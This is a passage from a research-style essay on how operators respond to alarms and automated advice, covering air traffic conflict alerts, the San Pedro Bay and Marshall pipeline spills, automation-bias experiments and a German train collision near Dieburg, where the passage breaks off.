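A conflict alert appears on US air traffic controllers' radar displays when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the records of 495 such alerts at US en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They used radar tracks to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how soon. False alerts made up 45% of the total, and the rate ranged from 28% at one centre to 58% at another.

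Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers at the centres with the most false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them more slowly, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to disregard the system. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the conference version of the analysis, also reports that a higher share of false alerts was not associated with more losses of separation.

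The result covers only a limited range of false-alert shares, though. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, and people in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still answered quickly at that level. The study compared only five centres, which probably also differed in traffic and staffing, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

In early 2006, air traffic controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert in one midair collision and one near miss with an antenna. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed to 11 investigations since 2002 with the same problem. Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, asked for a study. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings.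 They counted a response whenever a controller spoke to a pilot or another controller about the conflict.

Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts at en-route centres and 44% of those at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was heading too low, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of the unanswered alerts and warnings led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's mistake that lets aircraft get too close, and neither did any of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample from which the researchers drew the 607 they studied.

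Most of the missing responses had an innocent explanation. About half of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace, and controllers had agreed their movements in advance. Another 31% of en-route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that a controller needs at least 20 seconds to notice an alert, decide, speak to the pilot and see the aircraft respond, so the alerts played no part in ending these conflicts. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

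Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were "nuisance alerts", correct by the software's rules but of no use to the controller. This category is broader than the false alerts that Wickens and colleagues counted, because it includes true alerts about conflicts the controller has already dealt with. Allendoerfer's team warned that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers, but their data could not show whether this had happened, because a recording sounds the same whether a controller judged that no action was necessary or never noticed the alert.

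False alerts can be much more common than this. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) covers West African upper airspace, where three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from January to November 2023. Only two were true, a PPV of 0.6%. In 258 cases, the system had failed to match an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, and usually treated one aircraft as two that were about to collide. The other 55 false alerts involved aircraft that were a safe distance apart. Diack and colleagues traced these to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record before it had left their airspace.

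No incident followed from any of the alerts. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Those seven responses are the clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect in any of the air traffic studies. But there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so the controllers had almost nothing to miss, and other, more accurate warnings let them see conflicts earlier.

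Some collisions do follow an alert. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). NTSB investigators told the board that the first conflict alert came 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart (NTSB, 2026). Allendoerfer and colleagues thought a response needs at least 20 seconds, which would have left no more than 6 seconds to spare. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was one of nearly half a dozen such alerts that evening, and that the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue a formal safety alert.

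The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports that investigators found controllers at the airport were often overwhelmed and had probably become desensitised to near misses. The investigators did not blame false alarms. Because a near miss is a real danger that ends without an accident, controllers who see many of them may come to regard the danger as normal even if they still believe the alerts.

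### The leak in San Pedro Bay

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude oil 17 miles from a group of platforms off California to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors over it in high winds, and nobody told the company that ran it, Beta Offshore. The damaged pipe began to leak on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) reconstructs how the controllers responded.

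The controllers worked on one of the platforms and had a leak detector that compared how much oil entered the pipeline with how much reached shore. Beta's written procedure required them, in bold red letters, to shut the pipeline down if they suspected a leak or the detector indicated one. They then had to close valves at three locations to isolate it.

The first alarm sounded at 16:10. The crew had just repaired a tank that separates water from the oil, after a failure that sent up to 100 times the usual amount of water into the line. The day controller and the night controller, who was already up helping with the tank, assumed that the water had set off the detector and left one pump running for about an hour.

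| Alarm | What the controllers did | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | Stopped the pump at about 17:10 to let the line settle | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | Stopped the pump after a minute; had the platform searched for leaks | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | Stopped the pump at 19:42; called in a superintendent, who rebooted the detector | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | Stopped the pump at 20:43; switched flow meters on restarting | 21:12 |
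| 21:23 | Stopped the pump after a minute; found no fault in the meters or valves | 21:44 |
| 22:01 | Stopped the pump at 22:33 | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | Kept pumping for a manual leak test, then stopped and sent out a boat | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | Stopped the pump for the last time at 06:04 | |

The pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours after the first alarm. At 08:09, in daylight, a boat crew found a slick 1.5 miles long. The pipe had released an estimated 588 barrels, and the damage and clean-up cost about $160 million. According to the federal pipeline regulator, about 34 barrels had escaped in the first five minutes after the first alarm, so a prompt shutdown and isolation would have kept most of the oil in the pipe.

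The controllers worked on the alarms all night, and twice stopped the pump within about a minute. But they never closed the valves to isolate the line, because they were looking for a fault in the detector rather than a hole in the pipe.

This explanation was convincing partly because the line really did contain far too much water. The detector also wrongly located the leak at mile 0, the platform itself, so a crew member inspected the equipment and the water there and found no oil. The controllers took this as further evidence that the alarms were false.

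The night controller told investigators that he had experienced false leak alarms on this pipeline before. The day controller said that when the first alarm sounded, he was "thinking that it was just a regular loss of communication". He said it hadn't dawned on him that there was a leak "because it happens to us all the time". He was referring to the loss-of-communication alarm, a separate alarm that sounded when the data link between the platform and the shore dropped out for ten seconds or more. It had gone off six times in one two-hour period that day.

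The NTSB found no correlation in the records between the communication alarms and the leak alarms. The day controller's experience with one alarm had therefore made him trust a largely unrelated one less. Lee and See would call this a lack of specificity, because he did not judge each function separately. Most of the laboratory experiments gave people a single alarm, so they could not have shown distrust spreading from one alarm to another.

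The NTSB put most weight on training. Neither controller had received formal training on the leak detector or practised on a simulator. The day controller recalled occasional drills for an oil leak, but Beta could not produce records of any simulated emergency shutdown in the previous five years. The day controller was also very tired, having worked an 18-hour shift because the night controller was delayed on the way to the platform, slept for about two hours and returned to the desk at about 05:00. The NTSB accepted that fatigue had probably affected him but attributed the wrong response to poor training, partly because the night controller had agreed with him. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the night controller may also have been tired by the time of the later restarts. He had been awake since about 14:00 and was alone at the desk for most of the night.

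Eight alarms in one night are strong evidence of a leak if false alarms occur independently. With the 99% leak detector, whose alarms are true 9% of the time, a second alarm would then raise the chance of a leak to 91% and a third to 99.9%. But a lasting cause, such as water in the line, could set off the detector every time the pump ran, and further alarms would add almost no evidence. That night, the alarm returned within 10 to 17 minutes of every restart, as it would have with either a leak or a detector set off by water.

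The controllers did get better evidence. Between 00:20 and 02:20, they and the superintendent compared meter readings by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were leaving the platform but not reaching the shore. They stopped the pump and sent out a boat, whose crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights and reported no oil. The night controller then restarted the pump.

### The spill at Marshall

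The spill at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010 was more than 30 times as large, but the reasoning was much the same. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), an Enbridge pipeline broke in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, the control centre in Edmonton received several alarms, including one for a large imbalance between the oil entering and leaving the line. An analyst attributed this to column separation, a gap that forms in the oil when the pressure in part of a line falls too low. The alarm cleared by itself, as it always did once the flow stopped, and the two operators on duty stopped worrying.

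The next shift restarted the line twice, and the alarms returned each time. A company rule required operators to shut down if they could not end a column separation within ten minutes, but they pumped for about an hour on the first attempt and half an hour on the second. Enbridge had adopted the rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota. There, according to an NTSB summary quoted by The Tyee (2012), control-room staff also blamed column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour.

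During the first restart, the operator at the desk told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or "I'm leaking". But the analyst told a shift leader that the alarm was "false", because the software was unreliable during column separation, and a supervisor advised trying again. After 17 hours, an employee of a local utility phoned to report oil in a creek. About 843,000 gallons (20,000 barrels) had escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts. Column separation was familiar on this line, with three cases in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*.

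In both accidents, the staff had an ordinary explanation for the alarms, and false alarms made it easier to believe. This failure differs from the cry-wolf effect in the experiments, because the controllers in San Pedro Bay and Edmonton spent hours on the alarms but misdiagnosed them.

### Why the outcomes differed

Air traffic controllers follow the aircraft whether or not an alert sounds. They also know which turns and descents the pilots have agreed to, information the software may not have, and can ask a pilot directly. When an alert appears, they often already have an opinion about that pair of aircraft. The pipeline controllers, by contrast, depended largely on the same meters and pressure gauges as the detector, or had to send someone to look.

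People outside the control rooms had independent evidence. At 18:13, two hours after the first alarm in San Pedro Bay, the crew of a passing vessel saw an oil sheen and reported it to the Coast Guard. Nobody told Beta, because nobody knew where the oil came from. In Marshall, residents called the emergency number about a strong smell on the evening of the rupture, but fire crews did not find the source. The next morning, an Enbridge regional manager doubted that the line had broken, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls".

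How reliable a check is matters as much as whether operators have one. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the check was always right. In San Pedro Bay, the controllers had the water searched in the wrong place and then in the dark, so either search could easily have missed a leak. Operators who treat such a search as proof that the pipe is sound end up more confident in the wrong answer than if they had not checked.

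Responding to an alarm also disrupts operations more on a pipeline than in air traffic control. A controller can turn an aircraft with a radio exchange that lasts about 11 seconds on average, and if the alert was false, the flight is slightly longer. Isolating a pipeline stops deliveries until someone has shown that the pipe is sound. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told Inside Climate News that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. Even then, on cost alone, shutting down is the better choice if a leak would cost more than 99 times as much as the shutdown. Cost does not fully explain what happened in San Pedro Bay. The controllers stopped the pump eight times, and the NTSB's findings do not mention any pressure to keep the oil moving. Stopping the pump for half an hour may even have done harm, because it felt cautious without committing them to isolating the line.

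Air traffic controllers also get far more practice. They routinely turn aircraft away from each other, so responding to a true alert uses a familiar skill. The San Pedro Bay controllers had never dealt with a major leak, even in a simulation. Practice alone would probably not have been enough, though. The Edmonton staff knew the ten-minute rule well but convinced themselves they could exceed it. One of them had found a draft procedure that allowed more time when the cause was known to be column separation, but in this case the cause was uncertain.

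True alerts are also far more common in air traffic control. More than half of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, so controllers regularly see what a real one looks like. A pipeline controller may work for years without a real leak, and each false alarm in that time makes the next one look false too. True alerts were just as rare for the West African controllers as for pipeline controllers, but no incident followed. The West African controllers had an independent view of the traffic, which suggests that such a view matters more than how often alerts are true. But the sample contained only two true alerts, so the comparison is weak. Aviation and pipelines differ in all of these ways at once, so nobody can tell from these cases how much each difference contributed.

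### What accident reports and routine records leave out

The NTSB investigated these pipelines because they had spilled oil. A major accident report is unlikely to include a controller who isolates a line at the first alarm and limits a leak to a few barrels, or one who correctly dismisses a false alarm. The ignored alarms at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee likewise became known because intruders got in. If 99 alarms in 100 are false and a controller dismisses all of them, investigators will read about the one real alarm but not the 99 correct dismissals.

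Accident reports therefore cannot show how often false alarms lead operators to dismiss a real one. They also cannot show whether the San Pedro Bay controllers would have acted differently without the earlier false alarms, since the water in the line might have misled them anyway. The controllers gave their accounts after they knew the leak was real, when a long record of false alarms was a natural explanation to offer.

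A better test would follow every leak alarm, including those that controllers handled well, for several years on pipelines with different false alarm rates. Some of the data may already exist, because Beta's procedure required staff to record and analyse false alarms every month.

The air traffic studies have the opposite weakness, because they sample ordinary days and accidents are rare. Even if one conflict alert in every 1,000 ended in an operational error, there would be about a one-in-five chance of finding no such errors among the FAA's 1,573 alerts.

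## When do operators follow a machine that is wrong?

The pipeline controllers in San Pedro Bay and Edmonton rejected true alarms. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and follow a system that is wrong. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator does nothing about a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong output, either without looking at the evidence against it or despite having seen it. In Meyer's terms, an omission error is reliance on the absence of an alarm when the system has missed a problem, and a commission error is often compliance with a false alarm.

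Operators who follow a wrong output are not necessarily careless. Nobody at a busy desk can check everything, and operators who always follow a system that is right 99 times in 100 will be wrong about once in 100 times. To call this a bias, researchers have to show that operators follow wrong outputs more often than the time and effort of checking would justify.

### Silent failures and wrong directives

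In a 1999 paper, psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people miss more problems with an automatic monitor than without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button as they passed each waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitor that announced these events and directed a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

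The monitor stayed silent during six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive during another six. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The unaided group's figure for the wrong-directive events is derived from the other figures by subtraction.

| Type of event | Events | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
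| Monitor silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Monitor wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Yet the group with the monitor did better overall, because its members noticed many ordinary events that the others missed.

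The monitor increased users' correct responses by about 0.13 for each event it handled properly and reduced them by about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, the monitor would stop helping once its reliability fell to about 80%, roughly in line with Wickens and Dixon's limit of about 70%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the events the monitor got wrong were the dangerous ones, it could do harm at a much lower failure rate.

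Trained pilots made commission errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one of the events, a false message from the crew-alerting system that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

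The pilots therefore knew the right rule but did not apply it. Fear of a real fire may explain some of the shutdowns, since a burning engine is far worse than one shut down needlessly. But it doesn't explain why the pilots didn't use the indicators in front of them.

### Looking less often at the raw readings

An operator who expects a system to report problems has less reason to look at the readings it monitors. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, showed that this depends strongly on the operator's experience with the system. Participants did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges and corrected deviations. When it failed to correct one, they had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low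 every ten minutes for others.

People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, participants whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all of the failures. People in the constant-reliability group were evidently able to see the failures but were attending to their manual tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern more widely, with people making more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators are therefore most likely to miss the rare failures of a control-room system that works steadily for months.

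Looking slightly less often can make people miss many more events. In Skitka's experiment, a needle that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at the gauge every ten seconds would catch every event, while one who glanced every 17 seconds would catch about 59% of them, which is the aided group's rate for all six silent events. Most of the omission errors could therefore be explained if the monitor lengthened the gap between glances by just seven seconds.

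The same thing can happen to air traffic controllers, who seemed to benefit in the field studies from following the aircraft themselves. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a simulated sector in which pilots chose their own routes. A conflict probe, software of the same kind as the conflict alert, helped the controllers and reduced their workload when it was reliable. In a second experiment, the probe was inaccurate, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

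The radar display gave these controllers the independent view that the pipeline controllers lacked, but it protected only those who kept using it. The result may not fully apply to ordinary traffic, where controllers assign the routes themselves.

Operators may fail to intervene even when they are looking in the right direction. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

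### Taking the output as the answer

Less monitoring explains omission errors well, but it does not fully explain commission errors, because a directive draws attention to the gauge that would contradict it. People might look at the gauge and discount it, or they might accept the directive without looking.

To try to separate these possibilities, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engined aircraft in which the computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varying from 50% to 90% or more. They almost always followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from not checking, since people weighed the evidence sensibly once they had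 it.

That conclusion depends on hypothetical choices that came with exact reliability figures. Real operators rarely have such figures, and they may explain away a gauge reading, as the pipeline controllers explained away their alarms.

Two further studies found instead that people tended to favour action when only one of two sources recommended it. In one, 61 students imagined being shift supervisors at a nuclear power plant. Either the computer warned that the reactor core was overheating while the gauges were normal, or the reverse. Students leaned towards shutting the reactor down whichever source indicated overheating, and more strongly when a real fault could release radioactivity. Skitka called this an action bias. It may account for some of the commission errors in the flight simulation, where the wrong directives were usually to take action.

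Yet shutting down could be the right choice even when the more reliable source shows no fault. Suppose that the warning comes from a source that is right 80% of the time and the reassurance from one that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the chance that the core is overheating is

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

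Under the cost rule for alarms, shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real fault would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless shutdown, and a release of radioactivity surely would. Real overheating is much rarer than this calculation assumes, which raises the required ratio, but the students had no base rate to work with.

The effort of checking or correcting a machine also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. But in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study, a longer check made little difference. The findings differ partly because the annotators needed extra work to reject a suggestion,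 while the plant participants needed it only to find out whether the alarm was true.

### Leaving the job to the machine

People may also look less because they treat an automatic monitor like another member of the crew and leave part of the responsibility to it. People try less hard in groups. In one experiment described by Skitka, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

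The students in Skitka's study rated how much the monitor had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Higher ratings correlated with more omission errors (0.44) and, more strongly, with more commission errors (0.66). But the students gave these ratings after the task, so some who had followed every directive may have been describing what they did rather than why they did it.

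Skitka tested whether a second person would catch the machine's errors by having 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with one student in each pair flying and the other helping to monitor. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, so they were not monitoring full-time, but a colleague in a control room usually has other work too.

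Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, regardless of what the researchers had told them, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that making pilots feel more accountable would reduce errors.

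### Do training and experience protect people?

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. Automation bias also affects both groups and can affect teams. They concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

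Training can reduce how often people follow wrong directives. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, one group of students learned that they could verify the monitor's directives, and a second learned that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group's average was reliably lower than the others. That group still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and no kind of instruction reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect on either omission or commission errors.

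The difference between the two errors makes sense if attention is the main cause. Operators can recall a warning about commission errors whenever a directive appears, but during a silent failure they see nothing that would remind them to look.

Evidence on how experience affects operators varies with the task. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, wrong advice from a computer aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But Mosier's research found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experience may help people reject a bad answer in front of them while also making them more used to a system that seldom fails.

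Recent experiments with AI aids have had similar results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked unaided first and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates, assessing half of the images under time pressure each time. The AI improved their performance overall, but experts replaced correct unaided assessments with wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided judgement, relied on the AI less.

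The 7% figure measures more than automation bias. The experts made their first assessments two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so some would probably have answered differently the second time even without the AI. Everyone also worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Kahn and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by collecting both judgements in one sitting. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 people of similar age and education from a nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it, since cadets differ from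 the public in other ways. They could measure only commission errors, because every participant received a recommendation.

Automation bias seems to depend a good deal on who the participants are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments with AI explanations, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on work like their own and found much weaker evidence of the bias. The four studies that did not find it also tested experts on work like their own. Experiments with students, like Skitka's, may therefore overstate how often working operators make commission errors. The mock cockpit experiment is a reason not to dismiss them, since the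 pilots there were also doing a familiar task.

### When following the machine is sensible

A system can be wrong on a particular occasion even though following it is the best policy. If a share *w* of its outputs is wrong, following a wrong one costs *L*, and a check costs *c*, then checking every output pays only when

*w* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one output in 100 is wrong, that following a wrong output does 20 units of harm, and that checking an output does 0.1. Checking is then worthwhile because it prevents 0.2 units of harm on average. If the operator is also handling an emergency call, and checking does 0.5 units of harm by delaying it, the sensible policy is to follow the system and accept an occasional error. This is consistent with the behavior of Manzey and colleagues' participants, who checked fewer alarms once they had a third task.

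Workload does not excuse the errors in Skitka's first experiment, though. About one in 16 of the monitor's directives was wrong, so checking each one was worthwhile if following a wrong directive was more than about 16 times as bad as having to glance at a gauge on the same screen. The students thought about 18% of the directives were wrong, when the true share was about 6%, and their estimate lowers that ratio to between five and six. Not looking did not free them for the joystick task either, since they tracked no better than the unaided group and did not find the experiment any easier. They may still have cared little about a wrong response, since they were taking part for course credit.

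Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to research on complacency because even an operator who divides attention between displays in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure therefore shows complacency only if researchers can also show that the operator looked less often than was best. Researchers have rarely worked out what the best rate would be in their experiments.

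The pathology results need the same caution. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own, and they treat this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has been shown. But if the two estimates were equally accurate and their errors independent, weighting them equally would be the best way to combine them and would halve the average squared error. It would still make some correct answers wrong. If the true figure were 30%, and the expert estimated 30% and the AI 60%, the combined answer would be 45%. Showing that the experts followed the AI too much would require evidence that giving its estimate less weight would have made them more accurate across all the cases.

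Some researchers object to the terms themselves. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" misdescribes errors that have several causes, and that it encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of those causes. The word "automation" may also mislead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and found no difference in the clinicians' accuracy. Perhaps people tend to follow bad advice whatever its source, and automation matters mostly because it produces so much bad advice.

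### After people see the machine fail

Some experiments have found that people react too strongly to seeing a machine fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether to tie their pay to forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Researchers call this rejection of a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

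Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as dangerous as automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Teaching operators only to resist their machines would make such errors more likely.

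The results of Dietvorst and Skitka seem to conflict, because Skitka's students kept following a monitor that they had seen fail. They did lose confidence in it, though, and their estimate of its reliability fell well below the true figure. Dietvorst's participants made one deliberate choice between two forecasters, so a low opinion of the model could directly determine that choice. Skitka's students had seconds to decide whether to check each directive while they steered, and a low opinion of the monitor mattered only if it prompted them to look. A signaller with time to consider whether to let Automatic Route Setting handle a late train is closer to Dietvorst's participants, and a controller in the middle of an alarm flood is closer to Skitka's students.

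The timing of errors also seems to matter. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews how people use decision aids and cites experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it in later decisions. An operator who first uses a new system while it is faulty may therefore keep ignoring it after the faults are fixed, while a colleague who joins later may follow it too readily.

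### What a single session can miss

Most experiments give people an unfamiliar aid for an hour or so, whereas control-room staff may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the aid. They propose measuring four separate effects:

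- The immediate effect is the change in results when someone uses the aid for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has used the aid all along and someone who is using it for the first time.
- The global effect compares someone who has always had the aid with someone who has never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the aid after long use with someone who never had it.

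In an invented example, operators make the right decision 80% of the time without an aid and 88% on their first day with it. After a year they have stopped checking its output, and the figure is 83%. The immediate effect is a gain of eight points and the habituation effect is a loss of five, so the global gain is three. If the aid then breaks down and these operators get only 74% right, the skilling effect is a loss of six points from the original 80%. A one-day trial would measure only the eight-point gain.

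One-session studies can also overstate automation bias, because people who begin by following an aid too closely may later learn where it is weak. Wang and Baiocchi model this gradual calibration alongside growing automation bias and growing alert fatigue, a decline in responses to repeated alerts that resembles the cry-wolf effect. The students in Skitka's study used their monitor for about 67 minutes and saw it fail 12 times, far more often than most safety systems fail in a working week. They may have checked it more than operators who had gone a year without seeing an error, or less than operators who had learned which errors to expect.

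Many trials show the aid on a random selection of each person's cases and hide it on the rest. The cases without the aid then come from people whose habits the aid has already changed. If using it has made them worse at deciding alone, the comparison makes the aid look better than it is.

Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving the aid to some people throughout and to others never, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Comparing new users with people who have never had the aid gives its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new ones gives the habituation effect. The people who stop show how their unaided skill has changed. The design gives less precise estimates than simpler ones with the same number of people, which is a serious drawback in a control room with a few dozen staff. An employer would also be reluctant to switch off a leak detector or a conflict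 alert to see how operators manage without it, so that part of the trial would have to take place in a simulator.

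## What do controllers do when a safety system refuses to let operations proceed?

Operators may accept wrong advice from a machine, but when a machine refuses permission, the greater danger is often that the controller will mistake a correct decision for a fault. In three German cases since 2016, signallers made this mistake and sent one train towards another.

### Why a fault looks like a train

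On many lines, the interlocking locates trains with axle counters. Sensors at the two ends of a section count the axles that roll in and out, and the section shows as clear only when the totals match. If a sensor miscounts or loses power, the section shows as occupied and the signal into it stays red. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a failure leaves it in the less dangerous state.

A fault and a train look the same at the signaller's desk, since both turn the section red. Most unexplained red sections will be faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a counter goes wrong after one train in 10,000 and signallers lose track of one train in a million. A million trains would then produce 100 faults and one lost train, so a signaller who assumed that every unexplained red section was a fault would be right 99% of the time. But if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, one lost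 train in 101 unexplained red sections is still about 100 times too many to justify overriding without a check.

Signallers still need a way past the red signal, or one broken axle counter would stop traffic until a technician had repaired it. According to a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag, the signaller on duty directs trains by substitute signal when the signalling fails. This extra light lets a train pass a signal still at red and leaves the warning in place. A signaller can also reset the axle counter to zero, which turns the section clear and removes the warning for every train that follows.

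### How a train disappeared near Dieburg

*Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), by Germany's Federal Authority for Railway Accident Investigation, reconstructs a collision in the early hours of 19 May 2022, when three freight trains were heading from Babenhausen to Dieburg in Hesse.

At both stations, the interlocking showed signallers which sections were occupied, and a separate system showed the number of the train in each section. Signalling engineers do not class the separate system as secure, because it lacks the interlocking's protection against dangerous errors.

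At 02:52, the first train was already on the line outside Babenhausen and the second had not yet left the station. The Babenhausen signaller cancelled the route he had set for the second train. Because of the way engineers had configured the software, the cancellation moved the second train's number onto the line, where it overwrote the first train's number. The signaller noticed the misplaced number and re-entered it in the station, and the software then deleted it from the line. He did not restore the first train's number. When that train entered the last section before Dieburg, a blank entry appeared there. He deleted the entry, although the section was his Dieburg colleague's responsibility.

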